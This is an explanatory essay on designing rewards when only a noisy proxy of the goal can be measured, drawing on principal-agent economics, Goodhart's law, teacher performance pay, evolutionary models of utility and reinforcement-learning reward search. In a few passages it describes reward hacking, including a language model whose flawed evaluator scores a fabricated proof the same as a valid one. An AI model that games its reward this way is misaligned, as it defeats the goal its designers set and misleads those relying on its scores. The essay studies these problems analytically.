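# Designing a reward when only a noisy measure of the goal can be rewarded

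## The goal, the measure and the reward

Reward design is the problem of getting an agent to pursue a goal by rewarding what it does. It is hard when the designer cannot observe the goal and has to reward a measurement that tracks it with some error. An employer who wants careful work pays for work that a supervisor can count or rate. A company that wants a language model to answer correctly rewards the answers that a scoring program marks as correct. Economists call the designer the principal. The principal cares about the goal and sets the reward, and the agent responds to the reward. Some economists have applied this model to evolution, treating natural selection as a metaphorical designer and pleasure as the reward.

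For example, a school system wants pupils to learn but cannot observe learning directly, and it can base teachers' pay only on test scores. Learning is the goal, G, and the test score is the measure, M, also known as a proxy. The reward function, V, is the rule that turns a score into pay. If a teacher earns a basic salary w plus an amount s for every point the class scores, then V(M) = w + sM, and s is the strength of the reward.

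*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) takes the example from a then-current debate over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

An experiment in Pakistan suggests that both sides were partly right. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) reports an 18-month randomised trial in 234 private schools. Some schools gave every teacher a 5% raise. The others gave raises of 0 to 10% according to a teacher's rank within the school, with some ranking teachers by a manager's rating and the rest by pupils' progress in tests. Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by 0.09 standard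 deviations, about the average for such schemes. But in the schools that paid by test results, pupils' love of learning fell, class time on test preparation rose five-fold, and teachers yelled at pupils more. Paying by manager ratings did not cause this damage.

To check how much of a rise in scores is learning, Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, recommends a separate test that has no stakes for teachers, since they have no reason to coach pupils for it. The Pakistani gains hold up fairly well by this standard. The researchers set the final test themselves, a month after the contracts ended, and the gains did not come mainly from questions that reward memorisation. By contrast, in a Kenyan scheme that Pollock describes in *Teaching to the Test*, teachers responded to the reward with extra exam-preparation sessions, and their pupils' scores rose and then fell back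 to the level of the comparison group. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, from the American educators' association ASCD, reports that gains on high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to tests with lower stakes.

### Misspecification and hacking

A proxy can be wrong before anybody tries to exploit it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call a reward misspecified whenever the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. By this definition, a school system that rewards test scores has misspecified its reward if even one class has learnt more than another but scores lower.

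Reward hacking also requires an agent. It means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal or that harm it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a crude case from 1989, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve a performance rating.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and it is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies (rules for how to act) in the opposite order from the goal. The paper's example is a robot that cleans some of the three rooms in a house, but the same reasoning applies to a school. Suppose that reading, arithmetic and science matter equally, and that a teacher either covers a subject or leaves it out. A test of reading alone is hackable, because a teacher who covers only reading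 outscores one who covers only the other two subjects. A test of reading and arithmetic is not hackable, because a plan that scores higher than another on it never covers fewer subjects overall.

That safety disappears once teachers can divide their time more finely. A teacher who covers nine tenths of the reading course and all of the science does more for pupils than one who covers reading alone, but gets a lower score. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent may mix its actions at random in any proportion, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies in the same order as the goal and those that give every policy the same score.

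Almost every practical reward is hackable by this standard, so the definition is of little use for deciding whether an agent has done harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable test. It starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and counts a measure as a proxy if it correlates with the goal under that policy. An agent is hacking the reward if it optimises the proxy and thereby achieves less of the goal than the base policy did. For the school, the natural base policy is how teachers teach on flat pay. Whether the Pakistani teachers hacked their reward depends on what the school system wanted. They did not if learning means only what a good examination can test, but if it includes a love of learning, the answer depends on how much of that is worth giving up for 0.09 standard deviations.

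### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the monetary aggregate with the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

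The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more they corrupt both the statistic and the activity it describes.

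Strathern's wording is too strong as a general rule, as Goodhart's own later work helps to show. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a formula for predicting some outcome from people's characteristics. People want a high prediction and can manipulate their characteristics at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the manipulation, everyone inflates a given characteristic by the same amount, which is proportional to its weight in the formula. The statistician can then make the measure as accurate as it was before by subtracting a constant, so people bear the cost of manipulation and gain nothing from it.

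A school system could be in the same position if all its teachers drilled their classes for tests equally. Scores would still show which pupils knew more, but the drilling would have used up lesson time. An article in Education Next argues that policymakers should worry less about how well scores track achievement than about three weeks of class time spent on activities that build few lasting skills.

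### Three kinds of error

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, point out that several distinct failures share Goodhart's name. To separate them it helps to write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024):

M = G + error

If the error is independent of the goal, the correlation between M and G depends only on the ratio of the error's variance to the goal's. It equals 1/√(1 + Var(error)/Var(G)), so an error with a quarter of the goal's variance leaves a correlation of about 0.89. The correlation doesn't show where the error comes from, and two tests with the same correlation can need quite different treatment.

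Random error in a test score comes from luck on the day. One pupil slept badly, and another happened to revise the right chapter the night before. The error differs at each sitting, and the teacher cannot influence it. Averaging reduces it, so the average score over a hundred independent sittings typically has a tenth of the random error of a single score.

A fixed error affects a particular option in the same way every time that option is measured. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which happens to be right, so a marker who sees only the answer will give full marks for an invalid method. Repeating the question a hundred times does not help. Worse, a teacher who notices the flaw can teach pupils the trick. Wang and colleagues give an equivalent case from language models, in which a flawed evaluator gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the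 same score.

Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and those that raise the goal. Suppose an hour of drilling adds three points to the score and one point's worth of learning, while an hour of explanation adds two of each. Even if every question on the test is sound and luck plays no part, a teacher who wants a high score will drill, and the pupils will learn half as much per hour as they could. Economists have concentrated on distortion and noise. For example, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and the risk it imposes on the agent. Fixed errors matter more in machine learning, where a program can try far more answers than a teacher could try lessons.

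### When noise does no harm

It is natural to assume that a noisier measure makes a worse reward. Under some conditions it makes no difference at all, and these conditions are a useful benchmark. Suppose that the only error is random and that it averages zero whatever the teacher does. Then for any way of teaching, a, the expected score equals the expected learning:

E[M | a] = E[G | a]

If the school pays w + sM, with s greater than zero, the teacher's expected pay is w + s·E[G | a]. If the teacher maximises expected pay, does not mind risk, and perceives every difference in expected pay, however small, then among methods that take the same effort the teacher will choose the one from which pupils learn most on average. This holds for any positive slope s. The size of the noise does not appear in the formula, so a test on which the same class can swing by thirty points from one day to the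 next gives the same incentive as a perfect test. Where better teaching takes more effort, s affects how much effort the teacher will make, but the noise still has no effect.

The model in Holmstrom and Milgrom gives the same result. An agent who makes an effort t produces a score of μ(t) plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². With one task and a straight-line reward, the agent values the arrangement at

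w + s·μ(t) − C(t) − ½·r·s²·σ²

This is expected pay, minus the cost of the effort, minus a premium for bearing risk, where r is the strength of the agent's dislike of risk. The noise enters only through the last term, which is zero if the agent is indifferent to risk (r = 0). Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, often make a similar assumption. Skalse and colleagues, for example, allow the reward for an action to be random and then rank policies by their expected total reward.

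A reward that doesn't rise in a straight line with the class average can rank methods in the wrong order. Suppose one method leads to a class average of 58 or 78 with equal chance, and another always leads to 69. At £10 a point, the steady method earns £690 and the erratic one £680 on average, which is the right order. If the reward is instead £1,000 for reaching 70, the erratic method earns £500 on average and the steady one earns nothing.

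Paying by rank also makes pay nonlinear in the measure, which helps to explain a finding that seems to contradict the benchmark. Andrabi and Brown compare schools where managers rated teachers, and estimate that a scheme which teachers perceived as one standard deviation noisier lowered test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a large effect. The schools had fixed the spread of raises in advance, so extra noise in the ratings weakened the link between a teacher's effort and expected pay, much as a cut in s would have done. The noise could therefore lower scores even if teachers did not mind risk.

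The benchmark's other assumptions can fail too, and each failure raises a different decision for the designer. A teacher who minds risk will want compensation for pay that depends on luck, which affects how strongly to reward the score. Distortion affects which outputs to reward in the first place, and then how strongly to reward them; Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a poorly observed goal can cause trouble even when the agent does not mind risk. A teacher who cannot perceive small differences in expected reward may settle for a slightly worse lesson than the best one, so a straight line may no longer be the best shape for V. An agent that can search through a great many options for a high score will tend to find the ones with large fixed errors, so the designer also has to decide how hard to let it search.

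## Choosing which outputs to reward

A school that could measure learning perfectly might still get more of it by also rewarding something that comes sooner and is easier to act on, such as marking homework, even though marked homework has no value in itself. Paying only for learning would be the obvious choice for a teacher who knows exactly what produces learning and does not mind risk, but most agents are more limited. A new teacher paid only for what pupils know at eighteen has little idea which of today's decisions will matter.

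Economists came to this conclusion through a puzzle about evolution. If we think of natural selection as a designer, its goal is surviving descendants. But people want food, warmth and sex for their own sake, and they often give up having children to have more of other things. It seems odd that evolution did not produce people who care only about descendants and treat food as a means to that end.

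### Correcting an agent's mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an agent that makes one decision, whether to accept or reject an option such as eating food that a rival is guarding. The agent succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It receives a noisy signal about each probability. The crucial assumption is that it turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. A good statistician would trust a reliable signal more than an unreliable one, but evolution cannot build in the knowledge of which signals are reliable.

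The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and the designer can add a bonus k for accepting, whatever happens next. Let d be the agent's estimate of p − q. The agent accepts if k + d is above zero, so a positive bonus makes it accept some options that it believes to be slightly harmful. The best bonus satisfies

E[p − q | d = −k] = 0

The agent should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If this already holds without a bonus, the designer should reward success alone. The result assumes that the average true advantage never falls as the agent's estimate rises.

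In one of the paper's examples, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is pure noise between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. When this agent is undecided, p averages 1/2, which is more than q, so it ought to accept. A bonus of 1/3 raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%, while an agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time. The bonus therefore recovers four ninths of the loss from not knowing q, which is the most any bonus of this kind can recover.

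The best bonus corrects the agent's mistakes about whether to take an action, so its size does not depend simply on the action's value or on the agent's average error. An agent that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship. Suppose that when the agent estimates an option's advantage as d, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5d. If a typical estimate is 0.6, the true advantage averages 0.4, so the agent usually overrates the option. Those overestimates do no harm, because accepting is still right. The agent goes wrong when d is between −0.2 and 0. At d = −0.1, for instance, it refuses an option whose true advantage averages 0.05. The best bonus is therefore 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, even though this pushes the agent further towards an option that it already overrates on average.

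If the agent's estimate is a poorer guide, so that the true advantage is 0.1 + 0.1d, the best bonus rises to 1. This outweighs any estimate the agent could form, so the agent always takes the action. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking is close to this case. People can put it off for only a few seconds, and they have seldom had reliable evidence that they should.

The same reasoning applies to dangers that give no warning. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in a thousand and otherwise gives no sign of danger, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two people in a thousand and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per encounter, but survivors learn to avoid it, while people who cross the swamp learn nothing until the fatal bite. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore more useful than one of mushrooms. More generally, a designer has most reason to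 reward or penalise what the agent will not learn on its own.

The best bonus also depends on the setting, because the agent's errors differ between settings. A hunter may judge the dangers of a particular trip well but judge poorly whether to eat the steak already on the fire, since famine can follow many years of plenty. One fixed bonus for eating steak would be too high for hunting or too low for eating. Samuelson and Swinkels show that the designer can solve this by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten, although uneaten food has no effect of its own on survival. This would explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. In a numerical example, the best push towards accepting an option is 3/8 where the option's true value varies little, and 1/8 where it varies widely and the agent's judgement is more useful.

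### Combining what the designer and the agent know

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, show that rewarding intermediate outcomes can help even if the agent interprets its own evidence correctly, because the designer and the agent have different information. Over a very long history, people who ate fatty food tended to survive. The tastes shaped by natural selection therefore reflect more evidence about fat than any individual has time to gather, but only the individual knows where today's food is.

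There are two easy ways to use both kinds of knowledge, and Rayo and Robson think that neither is realistic for people. If individuals were born knowing everything that evolution "knows", it would be enough to reward descendants. If the reward could depend on everything an individual perceives, the designer could reward only the right action in each circumstance, and the individual would be an automaton. Rayo and Robson therefore study an agent that lacks the designer's information, and a reward that can depend only on the agent's action and its result. They prove that a reward of this form leads to the best action given both sets of information:

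V = G + bonus(x)

Here x is the action, and the designer chooses the bonus in the light of what it alone knows.

The theorem needs several assumptions. Some condition of the world is unknown, such as the harshness of the coming winter, and a higher signal to either party makes a higher value of that condition more likely. Each action has diminishing returns, and doing more of it is more worthwhile when the unknown condition has a higher value. If there are several actions, doing more of one does not reduce the return to another. The agent maximises expected reward and perceives it exactly, though Rayo drops the assumption of exact perception in separate work with the economist Gary Becker.

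For example, suppose a person has to decide how many kilograms of fat to put on before winter, and the harm from a wrong choice is the square of the error. Evolution's estimate of the ideal amount, based on past winters, is 10. The individual's estimate, based on this year's weather, is 4. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and evolution's is three times as precise (its variance is a third as large), the best combined estimate is ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5. The reward that produces it is

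V = G − 3(x − 10)²

The individual expects 4 to be ideal but chooses 8.5 because of the penalty for departing from 10. The multiplier 3 is the ratio of the two precisions. If the individual's information were perfect, the multiplier would be zero and the designer would reward the goal alone.

The result depends on the agent learning nothing from its own appetites. A person who worked out evolution's estimate from the strength of their hunger would already believe 8.5 was ideal. The same reward would then push them to about 9.6, because they would count the same evidence twice.

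Rayo and Robson illustrate the weighting with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are the greater danger in total because hikers have to cross so many. A strong inborn fear of bears does little harm, since hikers hardly ever have a good reason to approach one. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense to rely more on their own judgement there.

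This result is more optimistic than Samuelson and Swinkels's, since the agent does as well as anyone could with the available information. But it requires much more from the designer, who must fit the bonus exactly to every level of the action. Samuelson and Swinkels allow only one number for accepting, and their agent still makes mistakes.

### Paying for actions or for results

Employers can also reward both actions and results, but their situation differs from evolution's. Rayo and Robson point out that their agent has no preferences of its own, such as a dislike of effort, beyond those the designer gives it, and that their designer has information it cannot communicate. An employer can usually tell employees what it knows. If a head teacher knows that weekly quizzes help pupils, and the teachers already have a reason to want their pupils to learn, an email telling them about the quizzes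 may work as well as a bonus for each quiz.

Employees dislike risk, which gives an employer a separate reason to pay for actions rather than outputs. According to *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (Raith, 2008), paying for actions exposes employees to less risk but wastes knowledge that only they have.

Suppose half of all classes need drill in the basics and half need explanation, and only the teacher can tell which. The right method adds ten points of learning and the wrong one adds four. If the school pays for hours of explanation, it gets seven points on average, and luck does not affect the teacher's pay. If it pays for measured learning, it gets ten points, but has to compensate the teacher for the noise in the measurement. Paying for measured learning is better if this compensation costs less than the value of three points of learning.

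The case for rewarding actions is strongest when one procedure is nearly always right and the designer knows what it is, as with a pilot's checks before take-off. It is weakest when the right action depends on circumstances that only the agent can see. Many jobs include both kinds of work. An employer who pays for several outputs also has to consider how workers will divide their effort among them.

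### Searching for the best reward

In reinforcement learning, designers have usually given the agent a reward that simply encodes their own goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed choosing the reward by search instead. The designer fixes an agent, a set of environments and a criterion F that scores a whole lifetime of behaviour. The optimal reward is

r* = the r that maximises E[F(lifetime of an agent that learns from r)]

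The criterion F represents the goal, and the agent never needs to receive it as a reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that r* cannot do worse on average than a reward based directly on F, as long as the search includes that reward. This is true by definition, so experiments are needed to show whether r* does enough better to matter.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) simulated a bird that looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer judges the bird by how many worms it eats. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees a worm only when standing on the same square, and it does not remember which corridors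 it has checked since its last meal.

The researchers considered rewards with two parts. The bird received one part for having just eaten, and the other for taking an action it had not recently taken in the same place. They searched for the best weights on the two parts and then measured the bird's performance over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
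|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Given the best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Able to track which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The best reward weighted novelty at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147. A bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one moving at random. Perhaps it kept returning to where it had once found a worm, even though the next worm always appeared somewhere else.

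The benefit comes from making up for a particular limitation, so it goes away when the limitation does. In another experiment in the same paper, the bird can always see the worm but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The novelty reward helps if the bird plans a few steps ahead. At eight steps, the bird can plan a route to any worm from anywhere, and no reward does better than one for eating. A designer who upgrades an agent should therefore check whether the proxies that helped the old version still help.

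A useful proxy can also do harm if the reward for it is too strong. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions in a simulated world where only eating counted towards the goal but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalised thirst. The best penalty was only 0.04, though rewards could range from −1 to 1. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents ate too rarely.

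Researchers still frame the problem this way. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses language models to design rewards and poses nearly the same search problem. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the idea to a pair of AI agents, one that solves tasks and one that audits it. An outer loop chooses rewards for both agents, and an inner loop lets them adapt. The designer cares only about the resulting behaviour, which includes not wasting money on unnecessary audits.

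*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) lets the reward change as the agent learns. In a worked example, the first reward penalises one bad action and gives the maximum to every other action, including a second bad one. Once the agent has stopped taking the first bad action, a new reward penalises both. The first reward is useful early in training even though it describes the goal poorly.

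The search requires a criterion that the designer can calculate, and simulated worms are easy to count. But if F is itself a noisy measure of what the designer wants, a search through thousands of rewards may find one that scores well because of the errors in F.

### When the environment changes

A taste for sugar is the usual example of a proxy that became unreliable when the environment changed. It leads people to energy they need when food is often scarce and most sweet food is ripe fruit, but when sugar is cheap and plentiful, it leads many people to eat more than is good for them.

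Both evolutionary models can easily produce this result. For the agent discussed earlier, the true advantage of eating is 0.1 + 0.5d, so the best bonus is 0.2. Suppose food becomes plentiful and the true advantage drops to −0.1 + 0.5d, but the bonus stays the same. The agent should now eat only when d is above 0.2, but it still eats whenever d is above −0.2. If all estimates between those two values are equally common, the loss is four times as large as with no bonus. In the Rayo and Robson example, a person who correctly sees that they need no extra fat this winter will still put on 7.5 kilograms.

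But this is a weak prediction. Both models find the best reward for a fixed environment, and any change in the environment has to be added by hand. Once it is added, they imply that behaviour will err in the direction of the old bonus, and Rayo and Robson's model implies that the error will be larger where the reward gave less weight to the individual's own judgement. (With two equally precise estimates, the person would put on 5 kilograms instead of 7.5.) But neither model gives an independent reason to expect a strong taste for sugar. That would depend on how our ancestors misjudged food when they were undecided about eating it, or on how precise their information was, and nobody has measured either. The models make the sugar story more precise, but with different assumptions they would fit a weak taste for sugar just as well, so they could still be right if the story were false.

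The economists claim little here. Samuelson and Swinkels accept that old tastes and abundant food explain why many people struggle not to overeat, but say this does not explain why things of no evident evolutionary value affect utility at all, which is their question. Rayo and Robson say only that their mechanism may no longer be optimal in modern conditions, especially since contraception arrived.

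Simulations provide better evidence, since an experimenter can keep the reward fixed and change the conditions. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy to learn, while learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward for each of several lifetime lengths. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best reward led the agent to eat worms, and from 26,000 steps it led the agent to fish. When Sorg gave the reward chosen for 25,000 steps to agents with longer lives, they kept eating worms even though fishing would have scored higher. Tests on lifetimes of 25,000 steps could not have revealed this problem, because that reward was the best one in the search for those lifetimes.

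*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers make sure a reward works in the training scenarios they think of, but the agent will eventually meet others, such as a new type of terrain. It proposes that the agent should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training scenarios, and should avoid risks where that evidence leaves the goal uncertain.

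Samuelson and Swinkels give people much the same advice about their own urges. They think cravings in pregnancy deserve some attention, because selection has favoured tastes for nutrients that matter to the fetus, but that people should resist the urge to put on twenty pounds before winter, because the odds of starving have changed.

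## Setting how strongly to reward the measure

After choosing which output to reward, the designer has to decide how much to reward each extra unit. A stronger reward gets more effort from the agent, but some of that effort goes into raising the measure without serving the goal, and the agent's reward depends more on luck. When the reward rises in a straight line with the measure, a simple model gives the exact strength that best balances these effects.

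Suppose a teacher puts effort a₁ into explaining and a₂ into drilling for the test. The effort costs the teacher ½|a|², meaning half of a₁² + a₂², so each extra hour is harder than the one before. The two activities raise learning at the rates f = (f₁, f₂) and the test score at the rates g = (g₁, g₂):

G = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

M = g·a + noise = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + noise

The noise averages zero and has variance σ². The school pays w + sM, and r is the strength of the teacher's dislike of risk. As in the one-task case, the teacher values this arrangement at

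w + s(g·a) − ½|a|² − ½rs²σ²

Effort does not affect the last term. The teacher therefore adds effort to each activity until the extra pay only just covers the extra cost, which happens at

a = s·g

The teacher divides effort according to what raises the score, regardless of what pupils learn. Changing the reward strength s changes how much effort the teacher makes but not how the teacher divides it.

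The school has to make up for both the effort and the risk, or the teacher will work elsewhere. It can do this through the basic salary w, which moves money from one side to the other without changing what the teacher does. The best s is therefore the one that makes the total for both sides as large as possible. With a = s·g, that total is

s(f·g) − ½s²|g|² − ½rs²σ²

This is the value of the learning, minus the cost of the effort, minus the cost of the risk. It is largest at

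s = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) uses the same method for a single task. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), a Nobel lecture, gives the answer for one task as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where c″ is the rate at which extra effort gets harder. The formula above reduces to this when f, g and c″ all equal 1.

The model assumes a straight line, but there are reasons to use one. A salesperson with a monthly bonus target can push sales into next month once this month's target is safe or out of reach. With a straight line, one more sale always earns the same amount. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved in 1987 that a straight line is the best shape if the agent can watch its own results and adjust its effort as it goes, given the kind of risk aversion assumed here. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018) show in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*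 that a straight line is also best when the agent can gamble freely with its output, is indifferent to risk, and cannot be paid less than some minimum.

### Noise and distortion

Suppose only explaining produces learning, so f = (1, 0), and drilling raises the score twice as much as explaining, so g = (1, 2). Without noise, the best strength is 1/5.

| Strength s | Explaining | Drilling | Learning | Cost of effort | Net gain |
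|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Ideal effort | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a strength of 1, the teacher explains exactly as much as the school would like, but also does two units of drilling, which the school pays for too. Even the best reward gets only a fifth of the possible gain.

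In this model the gain always disappears at twice the best strength, and beyond that the loss has no limit. Too weak a reward can only forgo some or all of the gain, and half the best strength still gives three quarters of it. A designer who is unsure of f and g should therefore lean towards a weak reward. If the designer can sometimes observe the goal, they can also find the strength by trial. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal tried 21 reward shares over 3,000 rounds with a trained language-model agent that worked on maths problems, and settled close to the theoretical best.

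Noise lowers the best strength further. If rσ² is 5, the formula gives 0.1 and the gain falls to 0.05. More generally, let θ be the angle between f and g, so that cos θ is 1 when the activities raise the measure in the same proportions as the goal and 0 when the two are unrelated. The best reward then achieves this share of the ideal gain:

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

The first factor depends only on distortion and the second on noise and the dislike of risk, matching Baker's distinction between distortion and risk. In the example they are 1/5 and 1/2, so together they leave a tenth of the ideal. Even a measure without noise can deserve little weight, as the test does here. Baker had already shown in 1992 that distortion calls for weak rewards even if the agent does not mind risk. In that model, the agent acts differently in different circumstances, and the measure overstates the value of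 acting in some of them.

A weak reward may thus be right because the test is noisy or because it rewards drilling, and the remedy depends on which. Suppose drilling cannot affect a second test, so g = (1, 0), but the test is noisy enough that rσ² is 4. The best strength is again 0.2 and the gain is again 0.1. Averaging four sittings of this test cuts rσ² to 1 and raises the gain to 0.25. Extra sittings would not help with the noiseless test that rewards drilling. The school could instead rewrite that test's questions so that drilling adds one point per unit rather than two, which would also raise the gain to 0.25.

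If drilling reduces learning, the best reward may be zero. Suppose each unit of drilling bores pupils enough that they lose half a unit of learning. Then f = (1, −½) and f·g = 0, so the school should not pay for scores at all, even though good explanation still raises them.

The American bank Wells Fargo roughly illustrates the far end of the table. Holmström recounts that it rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers, measured their results daily and raised the targets. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts brought the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost much more through damage to its reputation. Opening illegal accounts is a more extreme response than the model allows for, because g is fixed in the model. A real agent under pressure may look for new ways to raise the measure,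 so distortion can grow with the reward.

The noise term has less empirical support than the algebra might suggest. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that studies have found no convincing link between uncertainty and the strength of performance pay, and that in a range of occupations the two rise together. These findings don't refute the formula, which describes the effect of changing only the noise. Uncertain jobs may also be those where the worker knows best what to do, which is a reason to pay for results. An employer therefore cannot determine the right strength of reward from a job's noisiness alone.

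### Tasks that nobody measures

So far we have assumed that drilling wastes time but does not make explaining any harder. Usually, though, time spent on one task leaves less for another, which is a further reason to keep rewards weak.

Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a teacher who can work on basic skills, which a test measures, and on higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The teacher does some of the second without being paid for it. Let c be the amount of effort on thinking skills that each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces. If the test has no noise, their formula for the best strength comes to

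s = (value of basic skills) − c × (value of thinking skills)

If both kinds of skill are worth 1 and c is ½, the best reward strength is ½, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. If thinking skills are instead worth 2 or more, the school should pay nothing for test scores. If teaching one kind of skill makes it easier to teach the other, c is negative and the school should pay more for test scores than basic skills alone are worth.

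Their most extreme case is a builder working on a house, where the homeowner can observe whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. They assume that the job is worthless without care, that the builder minds only the total time worked and not how it is divided, and that the builder is happy to do some work for a fixed price. Any bonus for finishing early would then lead the builder to spend all their time on speed. With a fixed price, the builder has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. The fixed price is therefore best, even if the builder does not mind risk.

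This helps explain why so many employees receive plain salaries. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentives. A franchisee owns the business and suffers if it declines, so a strong reward for sales is less likely to make them neglect it. The contrast fits the theory, but it is not a controlled test, since chains choose which restaurants to franchise.

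A designer can also change the job and keep the reward strong. If the school in the earlier example could ban drilling, it could raise the strength from 0.2 to 1 and get the full gain of 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to give the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong rewards and the rest to another with weak ones. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) suggests choosing a different agent. If a company can measure its profit well but its social impact badly, it may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than its investors do. The manager's own concern for impact then protects it, so the company can reward profit strongly.

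### Using extra signals

Adding even a poor second measure can help. Suppose the school in the drilling example also uses lesson logs to estimate how much drilling a teacher does, and r times the variance of the estimate is 1. The best scheme then pays ⅓ for each point of score and deducts ⅓ for each unit of drilling estimated from the logs, which raises the net gain from 0.1 to 0.167. If the logs were exact, the school could pay 1 and deduct 2, and the teacher would do the ideal amount of explaining and no drilling.

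In 1979 the economists Holmström and Steven Shavell each published a general rule, now called the informativeness principle, for when to use an extra signal. The signal is worth using if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, given the measure the designer already has. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it meets this condition.

Home insurance illustrates both sides of the rule. Good locks make a burglary less likely, but suppose they don't affect how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence about the locks, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The policyholder should therefore pay a fixed amount towards the loss from any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large.

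A signal can also be worth including in the reward if it shows how luck affected the measure. If a fire alarm interrupts a test, the school should allow for the interruption when it sets the teacher's pay, because the teacher has no control over alarms. Comparing teachers with one another can remove the effect of luck that they share.

The principle comes from a model with a single task, and Holmström warns against applying it mechanically to jobs with several tasks. An oil executive can't control the oil price, but removing its whole effect from the executive's pay would distort investment decisions. Employees often like cost targets because they can control costs, but costs are only part of what the company cares about, so the reward for cutting them should be weak.

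### Keeping the scheme secret

By the same logic, a designer should not add luck to the reward on purpose. In the one-task model, making pay partly random only creates risk that the agent will want to be compensated for. But people have long argued that some secrecy makes a measure harder to game. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service examinations should be unpredictable, so that candidates would have to study everything.

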